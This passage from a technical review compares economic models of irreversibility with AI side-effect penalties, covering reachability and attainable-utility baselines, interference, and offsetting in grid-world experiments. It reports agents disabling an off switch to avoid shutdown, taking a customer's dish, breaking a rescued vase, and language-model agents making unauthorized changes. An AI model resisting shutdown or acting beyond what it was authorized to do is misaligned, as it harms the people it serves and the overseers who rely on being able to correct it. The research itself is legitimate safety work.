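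Another problem is that slower decay not only makes emissions harder to undo but also increases the total harm from each ton, as it did in Pindyck's two-period model. Narain and Fisher count any resulting change in emissions as an irreversibility effect, and they find one even in a version of the 1998 model where the person learns nothing and so has no option value to protect. Making capital harder to convert, by contrast, doesn't change how well it reduces emissions. Part of the apparent dominance of lasting pollution in the 1998 model therefore comes from greater damage rather than from irreversibility.

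Changing the definition of sunk capital can also change the direction of its effect. Kolstad called capital sunk if it was durable, while Narain and Fisher object that durable equipment may still be easy to sell or convert. In their 1998 model, greater durability usually reduces long-run investment because less equipment needs replacing. In the 2002 model, it increases investment in the first decade because longer-lasting machines are better value. This is the opposite of what Kolstad found, although Fisher and Narain note that other differences between the models may be responsible.

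Finally, much depends on whether people can reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Fisher argues that they can, because events such as the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would raise the sea by five or six metres, probably become more likely as greenhouse gases accumulate. Investing in equipment then makes the catastrophe less likely as well as less harmful, which offsets the fear that the money will be wasted. In the 1998 simulation with learning, harder-to-convert capital raised consumption by less than 1% when the risk was fixed, and had no effect when people could reduce the risk. Fisher reports that in the theory behind the two-period model, making capital more sunk always reduces investment if the risk is fixed, but may raise or lower it if the risk depends on the stock of greenhouse gases.

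But a risk that depends on the stock does not always favour investment. Narain and Fisher find that if the catastrophe would end everything, and slower decay makes it much more likely, people may do better to consume more today than to wait "for a tomorrow that may never come".

Neither horizon suits climate policy well. Narain and Fisher wrote in 2000 that the main issue with greenhouse gases is how soon and how strictly to control them, and that the distant steady state is probably less important. That favours the two-period model. But a model that ends after twenty years overstates the loss from sunk equipment, since equipment can still be useful in the third decade. Such a model also leaves out most of the harm from a gas that lasts for centuries.

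### When a government can clean up later

Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, treated both decisions as options, as Pindyck did, but in a model where the limit on emissions often binds. The stock of pollution $M$ does $\theta M^2$ of damage a year, where $\theta$ fluctuates randomly around a rising trend. Each ton emitted benefits the economy by $B$. The government can also pay once for a clean-up that immediately lowers the stock to the level it would now choose. The clean-up costs $K$ for each unit of the stock.

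If no clean-up were possible, the government should stop emitting whenever $\theta M$ reaches

$$\frac{(\rho + 2\delta - \alpha)B}{2}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}$$

Here $\rho$ is the discount rate, $\delta$ is the decay rate and $\alpha$ is the trend growth rate of $\theta$. The number $\beta$ is positive and gets smaller as the fluctuations in $\theta$ get larger. The first fraction is the conventional answer, which ignores irreversibility. The second fraction is always below 1, so the limit on emissions lowers the best level of pollution. With Pommeret and Prieur's figures, $\beta$ is about 1.8, and the government should stop at a stock 36% below the conventional one.

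The same limit had no effect in Kolstad's simulation, probably in part because the benefit of emissions differs between the models. In Pommeret and Prieur's model, every ton brings the same benefit, so when $\theta$ rises above the stopping point, the government stops emitting completely and would remove gas from the air if it could. In DICE, each further cut in emissions costs more than the last, so some emissions are worthwhile even after bad news.

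The possibility of a clean-up has the opposite effect. Pollution that a government can clean up cheaply is not really irreversible, so the government can afford to emit more beforehand. The two effects cancel out when $K$ is about 10. At a lower cost, the best level of pollution is above the conventional one, and at a higher cost it is below. Pommeret and Prieur set $K$ at \$27.28 per ton of carbon dioxide, based on a carbon tax from DICE. At that cost the irreversibility of emissions has the stronger effect, and a government that ignored both irreversibilities would pollute too much. (In their conclusion they attribute this result to the irreversibility of the policy instead, which contradicts their own calculation.)

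The clean-up cost would have to fall by more than half to reverse the result. But nobody knows the true size of the fluctuations in $\theta$, so Pommeret and Prieur chose the largest their model allows, and larger fluctuations favour polluting less. The government in their model can clean up only once, and they expect allowing several clean-ups would weaken the result.

Larger fluctuations also raise the level of damage at which the clean-up is worth its cost. In this model, the best response to greater uncertainty is to emit less now and clean up later. Different irreversibilities can dominate different decisions, and a single verdict on whether to act or wait would obscure this.

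### Tipping points and polluting equipment

In Pommeret and Prieur's model, damage rises smoothly with the stock of pollution, but some natural systems change permanently once they pass a tipping point. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, say that when both irreversibilities are present, policy depends on two thresholds, one environmental and one economic.

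Whether the economic or the ecological threshold is reached first can matter a great deal. Suppose a lake turns permanently murky once it has absorbed a certain amount of fertiliser, and a town is waiting to build a treatment plant until the expected benefits are twice the cost. The town builds the plant in time if the benefits reach that level while the lake is still clear. If the lake turns murky first, the town has lost the clear lake by waiting, and may have too little left to protect for the plant to be worth building. A town that looks only at the economic threshold has no warning of this.

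Sunk capital can also be a reason to act sooner. In the models so far, it is a cost of acting because it is equipment that reduces pollution. But an economy that does not switch to clean energy usually keeps building power stations, and those are just as hard to convert. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva, 2018) cites an estimate that companies were planning to invest almost \$1 trillion in new coal plants.

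They show that if polluting capital cannot be converted to other uses, it is best to stop investing in it earlier than if it could. Suppose investments normally return 5% a year, and everyone knows that climate policy will cut the return on coal plants to 2% for ten years. If owners could convert their plants, they would keep building until the policy took effect. Since they cannot, a new plant is worth building only if it earns enough extra beforehand to offset the later losses. Ignoring discounting and wear, it has to make up 3 percentage points a year for ten years, for example by returning 11% instead of 5% for the five years before the policy. Returns can rise this much because old plants wear out and nobody replaces them, which makes the remaining ones more valuable. Investment therefore stops several years before the policy takes effect.

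This works against the green paradox, in which owners of oil, gas and coal respond to an expected rise in carbon taxes by extracting and selling their fuel sooner. Baldwin and colleagues look at the buyers of the fuel instead. Companies that expect a rising tax build fewer plants that burn it, so emissions fall in the short term.

In this model everyone knows the future, so the effect does not depend on learning or option value. Irreversible capital can still change today's investment if its owners will later want to convert it. In simulations based on DICE, Baldwin and colleagues found that this happens only if climate policy is strict enough. They tested a 2°C limit on global warming, for example. Under a mild policy, coal plants stay profitable until they wear out, so it makes no difference whether their owners could convert them.

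The same power station can therefore be a reason to act early under one climate target and irrelevant under another. The general result across these models is that irreversibility matters only when the decision-maker might later want to undo a choice and can't, which does not in itself favour acting early or waiting. Whether this condition holds depends on facts such as how fast the gas decays, how expensive the last cuts in emissions are, and whether the stranded capital would be a scrubber or a coal plant.

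## What does a reachability penalty charge for acting, and what for waiting?

A reachability penalty depends on what the agent could undo and on the baseline. Unlike the economic models, it does not depend on what anyone might later want to undo. If the baseline is inaction, the penalty for doing nothing is zero, whatever happens in the meantime.

### Why waiting costs nothing

If the agent has done nothing since the start, and chance events turn out the same way in both worlds, its actual state $s_t$ is the same as the baseline state $s'_t$. Each loss $\ell(s)$ in relative reachability is then 0, and so is the average:

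$$d_{RR}(s'_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_s \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; s) - R(s'_t; s)\big) = 0$$

The deviation can't be negative, so no other course of action has a lower penalty. Raising $\lambda$ makes no difference, because it multiplies zero. The same argument works for attainable utility, for truncated and absolute differences, and for any other measure that gives 0 when it compares a state with itself.

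Under the inaction baseline, doing nothing is guaranteed to incur no penalty only if the agent has done nothing since the start. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing for one step incurs no penalty, whatever the agent did before. Some designers choose the stepwise baseline partly for this reason. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which describes an agent that anticipates the effects of its actions in imagined situations, adopts it because it "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty".

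### A painting and a seal

An invented example shows what this means when both acting and waiting are irreversible. A leak in a museum storeroom will ruin a painting within one time step. The valve that stops the water is in a cabinet closed with an antique wax seal, and the agent can open the cabinet only by breaking the seal. Nobody can restore either object. There are four possible states:

- **Both intact.** The agent can reach all four states.
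- **Seal broken**, with the painting intact. The agent can reach only this state and "both lost", since it could still destroy the painting.
- **Painting ruined**, with the seal intact. The agent can reach only this state and "both lost".
- **Both lost.** The agent can reach no other state.

Suppose the designers use relative reachability with a truncated difference and $\gamma_r = 1$, so that only permanent losses count. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison state is "painting ruined", because doing nothing leads there. An agent that breaks the seal can no longer reach "painting ruined", which is reachable from the baseline. It has lost one state out of four, so the deviation is 1/4. Waiting gives a deviation of 0, so for any $\lambda$ above zero, the agent will wait unless its task includes saving the painting.

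Oddly, the 1/4 comes entirely from losing access to the state with the ruined painting, which counts as a loss because the seal is whole in it. The agent also gains access to a state in which the painting survives, but the truncated difference discards gains. In Pindyck's terms, the penalty includes the sunk cost of acting but omits the sunk benefit.

The starting-state baseline does count the loss from waiting. It uses "both intact" as the comparison state, from which the agent could reach all four states. Breaking the seal puts "both intact" and "painting ruined" out of reach, so the deviation is 2/4. Waiting puts "both intact" and "seal broken" out of reach, so the deviation is also 2/4. The two would still tie if the painting were worth far more than the seal.

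Counting states can break the tie, but the count depends on how many places each object can be, which has nothing to do with what the object is worth. Suppose the agent can hang the intact painting in any of three rooms, while a ruined painting goes in the bin. There are now eight states: three places for an intact painting plus one for a ruined painting, each with the seal whole or broken. Under the starting-state baseline, breaking the seal puts four of the eight out of reach and waiting puts six out of reach, so the agent saves the painting. If the intact seal can be in three places and the intact painting in only one, the numbers are reversed and the agent lets the water in.

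Lindner and colleagues describe a similar failure with a different measure. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste that is harmless. Adjusting $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the penalty is proportional to the wrong quantity.

One remedy, suggested by Krakovna and colleagues, is to replace the equal weights in relative reachability with weights learned from human feedback. Suppose people assign 0.4 to "both intact", 0.4 to "seal broken", 0.15 to "painting ruined" and 0.05 to "both lost", because they care mostly about the painting. Under the starting-state baseline, breaking the seal now has a deviation of 0.55 and waiting has one of 0.80, so the agent acts. Under the inaction baseline, the deviation for breaking the seal falls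 to 0.15, but the deviation for waiting is still 0, whatever the weights.

If saving the painting is part of the agent's task, the inaction baseline also favors waiting to act. Suppose the water will take ten steps to reach the painting. If the agent breaks the seal at once, both objects remain intact in the baseline for the next ten steps, so the deviation is 2/4 until the baseline painting is destroyed, when it falls to 1/4. The stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts has a similar effect. If each future step counts 10% less than the one before, breaking the seal ten steps early gives a deviation of about 0.41, compared with 0.25 at the last moment.

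A careful person might also leave the seal alone for as long as possible. But she would allow for the chance that the water comes early, because she would regret losing the painting. If the painting were lost, the agent would lose its task reward, but it would receive no penalty for having waited too long.

The abilities in these calculations are also the agent's own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about AI systems that preserve care for others, points out that the futures protected by attainable utility methods are the agent's own options. In the four states, what the painting's owner loses counts only to the extent that the agent can no longer bring it about.

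### Why designers accept the asymmetry

Designers mostly reject the starting-state baseline, even though it counts the ruined painting as a loss, because it can lead an agent to prevent irreversible events that people want.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with a simulated sushi restaurant, a small grid with a conveyor belt. After each of the agent's actions, the belt moves a dish one square closer to a customer, who eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way.

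Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are for the best of eight values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 300. An agent scored 1 for leaving the dish alone and 0 for removing it. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to prefer one route to the other.

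The agents took the dish off the belt because once the customer has eaten it, they can't reach any state that contains it. Those states stay reachable if the dish is beside the belt. The two routes were equally long, so even a small penalty was enough to decide between them. The simpler measure from the first section, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, had no influence on the route. The agent couldn't restore the starting state whatever it did, so that penalty was always at its maximum.

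Naiff and Goel drop the starting-state baseline from their review for this reason, writing that "this level of stagnation does not seem desirable in the real world". A robot that prevented all irreversible change in a house would have to stop people from cooking, posting letters and blowing out candles.

### Interference and future tasks

The sushi agent's behaviour is an example of interference. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines interference and proposes a method that avoids it under certain conditions.

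Their method begins with a reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterward in the same place. If it breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Instead of subtracting a penalty, the method adds a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_t) = \lambda\, D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s_t)}\right]$$

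Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next. Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely to be the goal. $N_i(s_t)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal from $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that works as it does in reachability. $D(s_t)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before then. Some earlier methods rewarded an agent only for being able to return to its starting state, which is the special case with one future task.

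To define interference, they assume that the designer has chosen a baseline policy $\pi'$, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent should depart from it only to complete its task. To find out whether it has any other reason to do so, they set the task reward to zero and calculate the value of each policy $\pi$ from the auxiliary reward alone:

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_t)\right]$$

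There is an interference incentive if some policy has a higher $W$ than $\pi'$. An agent would then have a reason to act even if it had no task.

The method as described so far creates such an incentive. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a world of two states, which could represent a dish before and after a customer eats it. By default, the customer eats the dish at the first step, which is permanent, but the agent can prevent this indefinitely. While the dish is uneaten, the agent could complete a future task that needs an uneaten dish immediately, or one that needs an eaten dish a step later. Once the dish is eaten, the agent could complete only the second task. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 1$ and both tasks equally likely, keeping the dish is worth 0.855 from the second step on, and letting the customer eat it is worth 0.45. To remove the incentive, tasks that need an eaten dish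 would have to be at least ten times as likely as tasks that need an uneaten one.

The proposed solution ignores future tasks that would be impossible by default. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has followed the baseline policy from the start and is now in state $s'_t$. Both agents head for the same goal, and the first to arrive waits for the other. The real agent gets credit only when both have arrived, so $N_i(s_t)$ in the formula becomes the larger of $N_i(s_t)$ and $N_i(s'_t)$. An uneaten dish is now worthless to the real agent, because the imaginary agent could never obtain one. In the two-state world, keeping the dish is worth 0.405 and leaving it is worth 0.45.

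The proof that this works in general is short. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so that the same actions always have the same effects. Let $n = N_i(s_t)$ for an agent that follows any policy $\pi$, and let $n' = N_i(s'_t)$ for its counterpart. Then

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \lambda(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} \;\le\; \lambda(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{n'} = W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

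The inequality holds because $\max(n, n')$ is at least $n'$, and a higher power of a number below 1 is smaller. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as its counterpart, so it receives the full amount on the right-hand side. No policy can do better, so without a task reward, following the baseline is optimal.

In a deterministic environment, the future-task method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. It adds a proof and a derivation from simple assumptions, whereas Krakovna and colleagues call the earlier measure "somewhat ad-hoc".

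The proof does not cover environments with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose chance events turn out independently for the agent and its imaginary counterpart. Ignoring discounting, an agent that does nothing can complete a future task with the vase only if the vase survives in both worlds, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent guards the vase, the probability rises to 0.9, so the interference incentive returns. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the agent with a counterpart that has the same luck, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

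They tested the method in a version of the sushi restaurant where the agent had to take a longer route to reach the dish. The agent removed the dish in every episode without a baseline policy and in no episodes with one. They also tested an approximate version of the method, in which a small neural network estimated how well the agent could do at future tasks. In that version, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline policy and 0.05 times with one.

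In their other test worlds, nothing changed unless the agent changed it, so doing nothing preserved the starting state. Agents in those worlds had equally few side effects with and without the baseline policy, but that does not show that the policy has no disadvantages. The restaurant was the only world where something would happen without the agent, and that was a customer having lunch. The 2018 experiments included a vase that would break unless the agent intervened, but the agent received a reward for saving it. Neither set of experiments measured what an agent does about a loss that people would want it to prevent but have not mentioned.

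### Saving a painting and seizing a dish

For a reachability measure, saving a painting is the same problem as seizing someone's lunch. Suppose the agent can stop the leak by closing an ordinary, unsealed valve. The painting starts intact and will be ruined unless the agent acts. This is the two-state world with "eaten" replaced by "ruined", so the values are again 0.405 for saving the painting and 0.45 for letting the water ruin it.

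The version with the seal also has a counterpart, in which the agent can keep the dish from the customer only by breaking the motor that drives the belt. The four states are "both intact", "motor broken", "dish eaten" and "both lost", and the agent can move between them just as it can between the states of the painting and the seal. Breaking the motor has a deviation of 1/4 under the inaction baseline and ties with doing nothing under the starting-state baseline.

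A formula that uses only reachability and equal weights therefore cannot recommend saving the painting and leaving the dish. The starting-state baseline favours preventing both losses when the agent gives up nothing to do so, while the inaction baseline never gives the agent a reason to prevent either. The proof that rules out interference makes no assumption about whether the default is good or bad, so it also rules out unrequested rescues.

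Krakovna and colleagues accept this, saying that the baseline policy should represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action. A default can have bad outcomes, but they do not count as the agent's side effects because the agent does not cause them. Whether that excuses the agent is part of the debate about duties to prevent harm. In practice, the choice of baseline relies on people wanting, or at least tolerating, most of the changes around the agent. That assumption is plausible in a restaurant but less so in a storeroom with a leak.

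### When the agent prevents a loss

The inaction baseline never rewards a rescue, but whether it penalizes one depends on whether the differences are truncated or absolute. The table shows the deviation for each, with $\gamma_r = 1$. In the valve example, the agent could still ruin the painting by reopening the valve.

| Baseline and difference | Break the seal | Wait | Close the valve | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
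| Starting state, either difference | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Inaction, truncated | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction, absolute | 2/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

A truncated difference penalizes destroying the seal but not saving the painting, while an absolute difference penalizes both. Closing the valve harms nothing, but it has a deviation of 1/2 because the agent can now reach a state with an intact painting that it couldn't have reached from the baseline.

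Lindner and colleagues object to penalizing beneficial effects. They say that if an agent found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air with no downside while doing its other work, it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. Truncating the difference can remove this discouragement without encouraging the action. Closing the valve and waiting both have a deviation of 0, so even a tiny loss of reward from walking to the valve makes waiting better.

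A truncated difference still penalizes permanent rescues, though not temporary ones. If the agent closes the valve in a way that prevents the painting from ever being ruined, the state "painting ruined" becomes unreachable. It was reachable from the baseline, so the deviation is 1/2. Likewise, an agent that eradicated a disease would incur a penalty for every state with the disease that could no longer occur.

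Discounting also adds a small penalty. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, closing the valve has a deviation of 0.05, because a ruined painting is now one step away. This kind of penalty can be enough to make an agent put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt.

The main argument for the absolute difference is still that it discourages an agent from avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a world designed by Turner and colleagues, where people will switch the agent off before it reaches its goal unless it disables the off switch. Disabling the switch is like saving the painting, because both prevent a loss that would happen by default. Under the inaction baseline, agents with a truncated difference disabled the switch, and agents with an absolute difference did not. Under the starting-state baseline, none of the agents disabled it, probably because doing so was irreversible.

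A designer who uses the inaction baseline therefore has to choose between these risks. The truncated difference lets an agent prevent losses without penalty, including the loss of its own ability to act. The absolute difference discourages it from resisting shutdown, but also from closing the valve. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute difference can hinder desirable changes.

### What followed the grid worlds

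These experiments come from an earlier period of AI research. The agents moved around small grids, and the exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. Later work has taken several approaches, and most still assign no penalty to doing nothing.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses the welfare of others in place of the agent's own abilities. In one version, the agent receives a share of the reward that others are likely to receive while it works. This approach can distinguish between seizing the sushi, which would lower the customer's reward, and saving the painting, which would raise the owner's. To make this possible, the designers supply a probability distribution over other people's possible reward functions. These experiments also used a grid world.

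*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility to agents that can't fully observe their environment. The penalty uses an absolute difference and takes priority over the task reward, but not over deference to people, access to the off switch or honesty. Its reference is an imaginary noop that leaves the world exactly as it is, rather than a simulation of what would happen without the agent. In a world with a leak, that reference would still contain an intact painting, so the agent could incur a penalty for letting the water ruin it. It would also incur one for breaking the seal, so the two losses would again have to be compared.

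In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use a world without the agent differently. They define baseline value as the value, by the designer's preferences, of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. An agent's performance is detrimental if it falls below this baseline. Saving the painting would count as an improvement if the designer prefers the painting to the seal. If the agent lets the water ruin the painting, its performance equals the baseline, so it is not detrimental.

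Some researchers measure the side effects of language-model agents by what the user has authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. It counted any change or message the user had not authorized as "collateral damage", such as a comment on an internal ticket when the agent was asked only to reply to a customer. This happened in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which the agent achieved the user's goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%.

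This measure does not need a simulation of inaction, but it has the same asymmetry. Only changes the agent makes can count as damage, so an agent that changes nothing has a damage score of zero. Failing to do the task lowers a separate score for achieving the goal. If a meeting went ahead without a key participant because the agent was waiting for clarification, the benchmark would record no collateral damage.

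Other safeguards apply to individual actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two of them. POLAR is a system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software tools, has labels that can mark a tool as destructive or read-only, but they are only advisory. A safeguard that blocks irreversible actions would keep the agent from breaking the seal but would do nothing about the water.

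Training with penalties can also produce agents that do nothing. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap". When agents received a penalty for bad actions but no reward for good outcomes, their success rate fell to zero in every training run. The future-task proof suggests a similar result, since an agent with no task reward can do no better than follow the baseline. The recommended solution is to keep a reward for the outcome alongside the penalty. This gives an agent a reason to do its task, but a museum robot tasked with dusting the shelves would still have no reason to close the valve.

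## Should an agent undo its own effects?

An agent should undo some of its effects and leave others alone, but the usual inaction baselines do not distinguish between them. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out, but a robot that rescues a vase should not then break it, even though the vase would have broken without the robot. Closing the door and breaking the vase are both examples of offsetting, which means undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions to return to the baseline. The inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to do both, and the stepwise inaction baseline gives it no reason to do either.

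### Putting the vase back

Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world in 2018 to show the harmful kind of offsetting. A conveyor belt like the one in their sushi restaurant carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. An episode lasts 20 steps, which leaves plenty of time after the rescue, and moving carries no penalty. The agent should do nothing for the rest of the episode.

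Suppose the penalty uses the inaction baseline, and a vase that nobody touches breaks at step 4. The agent does best as follows:

1. At step 2, it takes the vase off the belt and collects the 50.
2. At step 4, the vase in the baseline breaks. The agent's vase is still whole, so from now on the agent incurs a penalty at every step.
3. It puts the vase back on the belt, and at step 8 the vase breaks.
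4. The actual world now matches the baseline, and the penalty stops.

The agent keeps the reward of 50 whatever happens to the vase afterward, so even a tiny penalty is enough to decide whether it puts the vase back. Suppose the world has only two states, "vase whole" and "vase broken", and a whole vase can become broken in one step. With relative reachability, a truncated difference and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, as in the experiment, a rescued vase has a deviation of 0.005. If the agent keeps the vase whole until step 20, the penalty applies for 17 steps and adds up to $0.085\lambda$. If it puts the vase back, the penalty applies for four steps and adds up to $0.02\lambda$.

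The table shows the deviation under several measures in this two-state world, alongside what the agents did in the experiment. "Unreachability" is the simpler measure, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline.

| Measure, with the inaction baseline | Deviation while the vase is whole | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | 0.01 | Put the vase back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 0 | Left it alone |
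| Relative reachability, truncated, discounted | 0.005 | Put the vase back |
| Relative reachability, truncated, undiscounted | 0 | Left it alone |
| Relative reachability, absolute, discounted | 0.505 | Put the vase back |
| Relative reachability, absolute, undiscounted | 0.5 | Put the vase back |

Krakovna and colleagues averaged each result over 20 training runs, scoring 1 for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one. The discounted versions of unreachability and truncated relative reachability scored 0. Each score is again for the best $\lambda$ they tried, so none of the weights they tried saved the vase. Agents with no penalty scored 0.98, so a penalty meant to protect things like vases caused the vase to break. Attainable utility, which they tested only with discounting, also led to offsetting when the difference was absolute. With a truncated difference, it did so only some of the time,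 probably because training had not fully converged.

The undiscounted, truncated measures give the agent no penalty to offset. They do not penalize rescuing the vase, because the agent could still break it and so has lost nothing. They did not penalize closing the valve in the museum for the same reason. An absolute difference penalizes both actions.

### Counting each effect once

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive by changing what the agent's world is compared with. At step 2, the baseline is a world where the agent does nothing at that step and the vase stays on the belt. The agent may be penalized for the rescue, but only once, when it collects the reward. At step 3, the comparison starts from a world where the vase is already safe, so standing still has a deviation of zero.

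Putting the vase back would now count as a new effect. An inaction rollout from that point ends with a broken vase, while a rollout from the baseline ends with a whole one. The agent would therefore incur a second penalty instead of escaping the first. In the experiment, every penalty with this baseline did well. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses this baseline partly because it counts each effect only once.

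The starting-state baseline also kept the vase safe, because the vase is whole at the start, but the same baseline led agents to take a customer's sushi.

### The door and the wind

The stepwise baseline fails when the agent ought to undo something it did. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. The wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

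With inaction rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because if it did nothing from then on, the door would stay open and the vase would break. Closing the door a moment later doesn't remove that penalty. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door would take an extra step, so the agent has no incentive to do it.

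Suppose that reaching the store is worth 10, the extra step costs 0.1, and a broken vase carries a penalty of 1. Under the inaction baseline, suppose the agent incurs that penalty for two steps before it reaches the store. The agent's total is then:

| Baseline and difference | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, truncated | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Stepwise, absolute | 9.0 | 7.9 |
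| Inaction, either difference | 8.0 | 9.9 |

With a stepwise baseline and an absolute difference, an agent that opens the door and then closes it is penalized twice, first for endangering the vase and then for saving it. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly because it still compares the agent's world with one in which nobody opened the door.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a more serious version. An agent driving a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and the car then moves at a constant speed unless the agent brakes. Farther along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, it incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian, whether or not it later brakes. By the time it reaches the light, the car will hit the pedestrian by default, so the agent would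 probably incur a further penalty for stopping.

In both examples, the agent's own action makes waiting irreversible. Doing nothing is harmless until the agent opens the door. After that, it destroys the vase, but the stepwise baseline still doesn't penalize it. In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong says he thinks this shows the penalty is time-inconsistent. The agent counts the broken vase against opening the door when it plans, but one step later treats the breakage as normal.

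In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a version of the stepwise baseline because it avoided both interference and offsetting. In 2020, they recommended running the baseline from the start instead, because the stepwise version misses delayed effects like the broken vase.

One combination from the 2018 experiment, the inaction baseline with a truncated difference and no discounting, seems to handle both examples. With it, the agent left the rescued vase alone. The same measure would also give the agent a reason to close the door, since the wind would otherwise put states with a whole vase permanently out of reach. In a deterministic world, destroying something can only reduce the number of states the agent can reach, so destruction never brings the agent closer to the baseline under this measure.

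The combination has other weaknesses. It ignores every effect that the agent could reverse, no matter how long that would take, so a robot could leave every drawer in the house open without penalty. The off-switch test also showed that a truncated difference gives the agent no reason to let people switch it off. Krakovna and colleagues advise designers who want to penalize reversible changes to use the stepwise baseline, but that baseline brings back the problem with the door.

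### Rewarding the finished task

Vika describes the choice as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Whether offsetting is desirable depends on what the task is for, and a baseline contains no information about that. The robot opens the door only to get to the store, so it should undo the effects of opening it. It takes the vase off the belt to keep the vase whole, so it should not undo that.

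The proposed remedy is to put this information in the task reward. The designer uses the inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and rewards the agent in every state where the task is complete. In the vase world, the designer would replace the single reward of 50 with a reward of 1 for each step in which the vase is whole. An agent that put the vase back would lose these rewards. The argument is that a designer can reasonably be expected to describe what an agent should achieve, even though no designer can list everything it should avoid.

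For this to work, the reward at each step has to be larger than the penalty. In the two-state world, a reward of 1 is enough for any $\lambda$ below 200 if the difference is truncated, but only for $\lambda$ below about 2 if it is absolute.

Lindner and colleagues explain why designers don't usually write rewards this way. Designers tend to reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt, because they can assign a value to every consequence of completing it only when the task is simple. Any consequence they omit has a reward of zero, so even a small penalty outweighs it. Lindner and colleagues also raise three objections to the remedy.

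They worry mainly that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects. Suppose the robot puts the rescued vase on the floor in front of a fire exit. A reward for each step in which the vase stays off the belt could keep the robot from moving it back, but could also outweigh the penalty for blocking the exit. Another difficulty is that many tasks have no finished state to reward. For example, a robot that waters plants or answers a telephone collects reward as it goes.

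The remaining objection is that a reward for each step would give the agent a new reason to resist shutdown. With a single reward of 50, the agent has nothing more to gain once the vase is safe. With a reward of 1 per step, an agent switched off at step 10 loses ten steps of reward. This assumes that the reward stops when the agent is switched off, as in the usual test worlds. Using an absolute difference discourages the agent from disabling its off switch, but it also raises the deviation of a rescued vase about a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.505. The designers would then have to offer more reward per step to keep the vase whole, which would give the agent more to lose from being switched off.

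For cases where designers can't reward the finished state, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. When the agent takes the vase off the belt and collects the reward of 50, the baseline becomes the world in which it does nothing from then on. The vase is already safe in that world, so the agent leaves it alone. When the agent goes to the store, it receives no reward until it arrives, so the baseline still has a closed door and an unbroken vase, and the agent closes the door.

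This hybrid requires rewards to be rare and given only for real achievements. Designers often add small rewards for progress to make training easier. If the agent received one for getting through the door, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the incentive to close it would disappear. The method also needs an inaction rollout at each restart to count delayed damage before it becomes part of the new baseline, after which the agent has no reason to repair it.

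### A test based on causes

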